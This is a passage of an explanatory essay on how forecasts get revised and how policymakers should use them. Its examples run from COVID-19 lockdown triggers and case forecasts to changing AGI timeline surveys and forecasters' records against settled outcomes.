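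The estimates then moved much faster in the other direction. On 23 March SAGE estimated that each infected person was infecting 2.6 to 2.8 others. By 31 March its estimate was about 0.6. An official who followed the direction of the revisions would have lifted the lockdown after eight days, although the lockdown had caused much of the fall.

### A vote every six months

The UK Parliament reviewed some emergency measures on a fixed schedule. Section 98 of the Coronavirus Act 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to continue the Act's temporary powers. If MPs voted no, ministers had 21 days to end them. MPs renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021. Most of the remaining powers expired in March 2022, two years after the Act became law.

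Like the reviews under the Montreal Protocol, these votes took place whether the news was good or bad. But MPs could only accept or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so an MP who thought the case for some of them had weakened could not vote to end only those. The Act also didn't specify what evidence would count for or against the powers. The votes didn't decide whether England stayed in lockdown, because ministers had made most of the lockdown rules under a public health law from 1984. Ministers reviewed the first lockdown regulations themselves, at least every 21 days.

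Reviews every three weeks make more sense than reviews every six months for an epidemic that can grow tenfold in 12 days. But someone still has to decide in advance what a review should look for, as Alexander had asked in 1976.

### Reopening on a trend and closing on a threshold

In April 2020 the White House published criteria for US states that wanted to reopen. Reported symptoms should be on a downward trajectory over 14 days, and so should either confirmed cases or the share of tests that were positive. Hospitals also had to be able to treat patients without emergency measures. A year later, Germany's "federal emergency brake" based restrictions on the level of new cases. When a district reported more than 100 new cases per 100,000 people over seven days, on three days in a row, restrictions including a night curfew began two days later. Schools had to stop teaching in person above 165.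 The restrictions ended after the rate had stayed below 100 for five working days.

Both rules used observed cases and not forecasts, but they can give opposite advice.

| Weekly cases per 100,000, two weeks apart | Trend in cases under the US criteria | German threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 400, then 350 | Falling, so the state meets this criterion | Restrictions apply |
| 5, then 8 | Rising, so the state fails this criterion | No restrictions |

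The first place has more than 40 times as many cases as the second, and reopening could quickly start cases there rising again. In May the CDC's more detailed version of the criteria also accepted "near-zero incidence", which fixed the problem in the second row by adding a test of the level of cases. The trend was also easy to misread, because if cases are flat and each week's count varies at random, the second week's count is lower than the first's about half the time.

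The American criteria were only advice, and many governors ignored them. In early May *The New York Times* found that in more than half of the states easing restrictions, cases or the share of positive tests were rising. Daily cases nationwide then rose from about 20,000 in early June to more than 65,000 in late July. This episode is poor evidence on how well a 14-day trend works as a trigger, since so many states never applied it. It does show that a trigger has little effect unless a government commits to following it.

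Germany's brake was binding, but its effect is hard to measure. The national rate was around 165 when the law took effect in late April 2021 and below 100 by mid-May. Statisticians at the University of Munich found that infections had already stopped growing before the brake began, so other causes, such as spring weather, vaccination and earlier local rules, may explain much of the fall. In 2022 an expert committee evaluating Germany's pandemic measures complained that the country had collected too little data to judge many of them. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the brake's curfews and contact limits in November 2021, but it was judging whether lawmakers had acted within their powers given what they knew at the time.

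A threshold also has a built-in delay. If cases double every week, a district that first passes 100 on a Monday will be at about 150 on Friday, when the restrictions begin. Those reported cases reflect infections from a week or more earlier.

### Case forecasts when a wave turns

Governments could in principle avoid the delay by tying their triggers to forecasts. In 2024 Velma Lopez and colleagues tested how well that might have worked, using about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US cases. Twenty-four teams made the forecasts between August 2020 and December 2021, looking one to four weeks ahead. Most did better than a simple baseline, and forecasts that combined several models did best. But forecasts were generally least accurate when cases were rising or falling rapidly. Each came with a range that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron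 waves grew, the ranges contained it less than half the time.

A policy trigger matters most around the start and peak of a wave. A model that extends recent growth will be wrong at the peak. If weekly cases go from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000 and then fall back to 2,000, the model will have forecast 8,000, four times too many. Assuming no change would have given 4,000. At the start of a wave, the model forecasts too few cases because the recent numbers don't yet show the growth to come. Adding a margin because recent forecasts were too low would make forecasts worse at the peak, as with the inflation forecasts of 2022.

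Observed data are safer for a trigger, and a government can allow for their delay by choosing a lower threshold. If reported cases are ten days behind infections and double every week, the true rate is about 2.7 times the reported one. To act at a true rate of 100, the government would need a threshold of 37 reported cases. Once cases are falling, however, the reported rate is higher than the true one, and the same threshold would keep restrictions in place after the true rate had dropped well below it.

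## What do the shifting forecasts of advanced AI show?

British officials could check within weeks how fast COVID-19 had been spreading in early March 2020. Nobody can yet check forecasts of when AI will match people at all mental work, a milestone that forecasters call artificial general intelligence (AGI) but define in different ways. Many of their forecast dates moved much earlier between 2021 and 2023, later during 2025, and earlier again in 2026.

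### Earlier dates in 2022 and 2023

In 2021, Metaculus members expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. They moved the date 12 years earlier in 2022, to 2037, and another four years earlier in 2023, to 2033. These figures come from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the If Anyone Builds It website, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that warns against building superhuman AI.

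These forecasts moved earlier, although the passage of time alone should usually have moved them slightly later, since each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates. For example, if a forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and she learns nothing else, her forecast of 2049 becomes 2051 after two years without AGI.

AI researchers' forecasts changed just as abruptly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. That date had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

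| Question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of the same | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 | 2116 |
| Average chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |

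The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than the year of news did. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" are 69 years apart, though the two phrases ought to mean nearly the same thing. The half of respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the results also depend on analysts' judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

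But Grace and colleagues asked the question in the same ways both times, so most of this trouble affects the level of the forecast and cancels out when the two forecasts are compared. An official therefore has better reason to believe that researchers moved their date by about 13 years than to believe the 2047 date itself.

Comparing two surveys doesn't cancel out a change in who answers. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and the 2023 survey six venues. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest. Still, only 15% of the people they contacted replied, and an earlier survey shows how much a new sample can hide a change in opinion. In 2019, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), newly contacted researchers gave 2060 as their date for human-level AI, close to the 2016 result, so forecasts appeared stable. But researchers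 who answered both surveys had moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

The last row of the table raises a different problem, because forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive supported more urgency but estimates of its danger did not. In 2023, researchers expected it much sooner than they had before, but did not think it more likely to destroy humanity. On a broader question, the average probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

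### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts and explains most changes to them. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives the dates by which two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, saw a 50% chance of AGI. Most of the dates come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

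| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| December 2024 (Lifland), January 2025 (Kokotajlo) | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his date back in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work. By November he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland revised his forecast in July because of corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and again in November because of the first results from a new model.

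Several newspapers made this change look bigger by comparing the scenario's date of 2027, which was the group's *most likely* year, with a later *median*, the date with an even chance on either side. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median falls after its most likely year even without any revision. Kokotajlo's median itself moved from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026.

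In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's date for this "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main evidence came from METR, a group that measures the longest software tasks AI can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would take. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, also impressed him enough that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to reach from three years of work to one. If the length keeps doubling every 4 months, that cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

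In August the dates barely changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had added two new ways of estimating them, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. If AI multiplies a programmer's speed by $u$ now, an automated coder corresponds to a factor of $U$, and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d \,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

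Kokotajlo's estimates were $u=2$, $U=20$ and $d=5$, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which moves the date to late 2027. Revising one growth rate can therefore shift a forecast by half a year. The full forecasts were November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland, both about half a year earlier than in April. The AI Futures Project's forecasts now also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, without government intervention. Some of its forecasters had not assumed this before, so part of the small change may come from answering a different question.

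Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Roughly, this means a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Their biggest reason was a METR report that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI itself. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

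Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not determine why their model had been wrong. METR's estimate is also loose, since METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the revision doesn't look like slow adjustment to old evidence. One new report led the whole group to revise their forecasts at once, and a planner who had extrapolated the tiny August revision would have expected almost no further change.

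Forecasts across the AI world also shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by late that year they were longer than where they had started, as Wiblin (2026) recounts. By the time he published his explanation, they were shortening again, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later.

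### The same people, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing samples by asking the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In mid-2025 the institute asked them how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. It repeated the question in April and May 2026.

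Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved. But participants revised their answers in different directions, with 15% going up by more than a point and 11% going down by more than a point. About 74% stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

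The 2026 survey also asked about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median date if that happens was 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and it reaches 50% closer to 2057. Superforecasters' median date under the same condition was 2047. The panel's definition of AGI includes a limit on cost and covers all non-physical occupations, but this seems unlikely to explain the gap of more than twenty years between its forecast and the AI Futures Project's. Neither group has revised its forecast by nearly that much in the last two years.

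### Forecasts that events have settled

No one can yet score forecasts of when AGI will arrive or how much impact AI will have in 2040, but many forecasts of test results, revenue and particular achievements can already be checked because their dates have passed.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | It did, in July 2025 |
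| Survey: best score on Cybench, a hacking test, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Survey: best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Panel experts, late 2025: hard coding problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | \$90 billion | \$100 billion by July |
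| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The two 2025 test results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which found that the median forecasts were mostly close, except on Cybench. The researchers' date, the revenue forecast and the August 2025 forecast come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The coding forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The coding test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so the 33% score meant five problems solved, compared with the two or so the experts had expected.

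In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, or about 2050. A year later they said about 2054. An official who followed the direction of that forecast would have relaxed less than two years before AI solved such a problem, and one who followed the level would have thought she had three decades.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and was on the panel, compared four kinds of forecaster over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd clearly missed two of his own formal forecasts, both times because he expected slower progress. He says he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster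 progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasts hedged this way will be too slow if the new trend holds and too fast if it fades.

Some prominent public predictions have overestimated AI progress instead. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as missed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site collects the loudest claims, so its results are weak evidence of how well experts in general forecast.

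In an older tournament on threats to humanity's survival, superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. The second rule extends the trend in the measured quantity, such as a test score, rather than the trend in forecasters' revisions.

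### Does a record of errors justify a correction?

When panels and superforecasters missed, they mostly forecast progress that was too slow, which is a reason to expect faster progress than they predict. This reason is weaker than the number of misses suggests, because nearly all of them come from the same few years and one acceleration that nobody could be sure would last. They are much like the many forecasts that missed the 2021 inflation surge. Forecasters also learn. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and has been more accurate since. A planner who kept adjusting his forecasts after that would be correcting for the same mistakes twice.

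The gap between doing well on tests and reaching AGI is larger still. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform most professionals at most of their tasks in every non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. Better-than-expected results in mathematics and coding bring AGI closer, but by an unknown amount. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, rightly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

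Suppose a planner applies the correction formula anyway, adding $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the last revision to the researchers' date of 2047. The corrected date is about 2046 if $\lambda$ is 0.1, 2041 if it is a third, and 2034 if it is a half. She can't get a usable $\lambda$ from the researchers' own record, because their revisions of −1 and then −13 years imply a value of 13, and the formula requires one below 1.

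Lifland's record is longer. Between July 2022 and April 2026 he revised his AGI date nine times, by about −10, −12, −3, −3, −1, +2, +2, −0.5 and −1.5 years. Nordhaus's regression on these revisions, with the constant set to zero, gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.6, which would be strong momentum. Leaving out the first pair of consecutive revisions cuts it to 0.3. The rule would also have failed at both turning points. In April 2025, after he had moved his date earlier five times in a row, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would have turned 2031 into 2030, but his next date was 2033. In November 2025 it would have turned 2035 into 2037, but he then moved his date earlier. The intervals between his revisions are also very uneven, and one person's revisions are not conclusive evidence about a field.

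A defensible correction would be smaller and more specific. For measured abilities over the next year or two, a planner should start from the current trend and adjust it only if she has a specific reason to expect a slowdown. For AGI, she has no record of past forecast errors, so she should shift some probability towards earlier dates without claiming to know the new median.

How much a revised forecast matters depends on the decision a policymaker faces. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If the years until then follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that implies about a 27% chance by 2033. If the median moves to 2034 and the curve keeps its shape, the chance rises to about 47%. Preparations that take ten years and prevent damage worth five times their cost are worthwhile at either figure. The change in the median would affect the decision only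 if the damage were between about two and four times the cost.

### Acting without a reliable date

Some people revise their own dates as soon as other forecasters do, arguing that anyone who expects to be persuaded next month should be persuaded today. This is sound if the others hold evidence she lacks. But in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept saying that automated AI research was near, alongside METR's measurements. Someone who counts the group's revision, METR's data and the researchers' statements as three signals has counted some of the same evidence twice. She would do better to look up the new measurement and ask how far it should change her forecast. If she had followed the group's revisions, she would also have pushed her dates back in 2025 and brought them forward again a few months afterwards, which is wasteful if each change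 means abandoning a project.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people have disagreed for so long that nobody should be confident in a narrow range of dates. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from when he wrote. He points out that forecasters are less certain than their headline dates suggest. At the time, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next and 37% for later ones.

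Ord concludes that governments should prepare more for an early arrival, because the world will be least ready then. He also thinks people should keep some projects that need many years. He gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He warns against ministers using expert uncertainty as a reason to plan for the date they prefer. A minister who wants to wait can easily quote the failed predictions about radiologists, and one who wants to act can quote the fall from 2049 to 2033 and leave out 2025.

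A wide spread doesn't excuse anybody from updating. Suppose a planner gives a quarter of her weight to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which puts the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%, and the rest to a view that puts it at 2%. Her own probability is then

$$0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.02 = 14\%.$$

That is high enough to justify expensive precautions, even though she thinks the project is probably wrong.

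Others want policies that don't depend on when advanced AI is forecast to arrive. If Anyone Builds It compares the situation to 1939, when Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons but could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. The site argues that people can't predict breakthroughs and may never get a clearer warning, so governments should act soon. The date still matters, however, because halting AI development for a few years sacrifices less than halting it for fifty, and because slower measures, such as training safety researchers, may not help in time if advanced AI arrives soon.

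Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to make one safe. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so if a pause pushed the date back, that would not be a reason to end the pause.
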